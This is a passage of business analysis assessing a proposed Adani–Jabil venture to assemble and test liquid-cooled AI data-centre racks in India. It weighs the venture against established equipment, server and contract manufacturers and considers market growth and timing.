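These companies sell to utilities, factories and railways as well as data centres, so they can keep their plants busy when data centre orders slow down. Few disclose how much of their capacity serves each market. The companies also have service engineers across India and equipment that has run for years in Indian heat and dust. Both matter a lot to data centre operators, which lose money whenever their power fails.

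They also lack a data centre business on Adani's scale, so they should find it easier to sell to colocation providers that compete with Adani.

Whether the market has room for another supplier depends on its growth. India's share of the global data centre market should rise from 2–3% in fiscal 2026 to about 5% in fiscal 2030, according to KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026). Established manufacturers will expand too, but shortages could let a newcomer win orders by delivering sooner. Adani could also give the venture enough early work to build a track record that other buyers would accept.

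### Where the plan would be new

The Adani–Jabil plan is most distinctive in proposing to assemble liquid-cooled racks and test them at full load in India in very large numbers. Netweb, HPE and Lenovo make some of the servers that could go into such racks, but none has announced anything near gigawatt output. The electrical companies make most of the equipment around the rack. Selling the racks and this equipment together, with one company responsible for installation, would be unusual in India, although Schneider and Vertiv can already supply much of the power and cooling as a package.

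The combined offer would mainly suit smaller companies that are building a new AI data centre and have no hardware team. It would appeal less to hyperscalers, which buy racks and building equipment separately and employ engineers to make them work together. The venture's most original product, however, needs hyperscale orders.

How much of this advantage lasts may depend on timing. Jabil did not expect a meaningful contribution from the venture before fiscal 2028, and its competitors already have factories running. Foxconn or Sanmina could add rack assembly to an existing site in less time than Adani and Jabil need to agree on a contract, choose a site and build a factory. A large order from one hyperscaler would matter more than an early start, because it would pay for the test equipment and show other buyers that the factory works.
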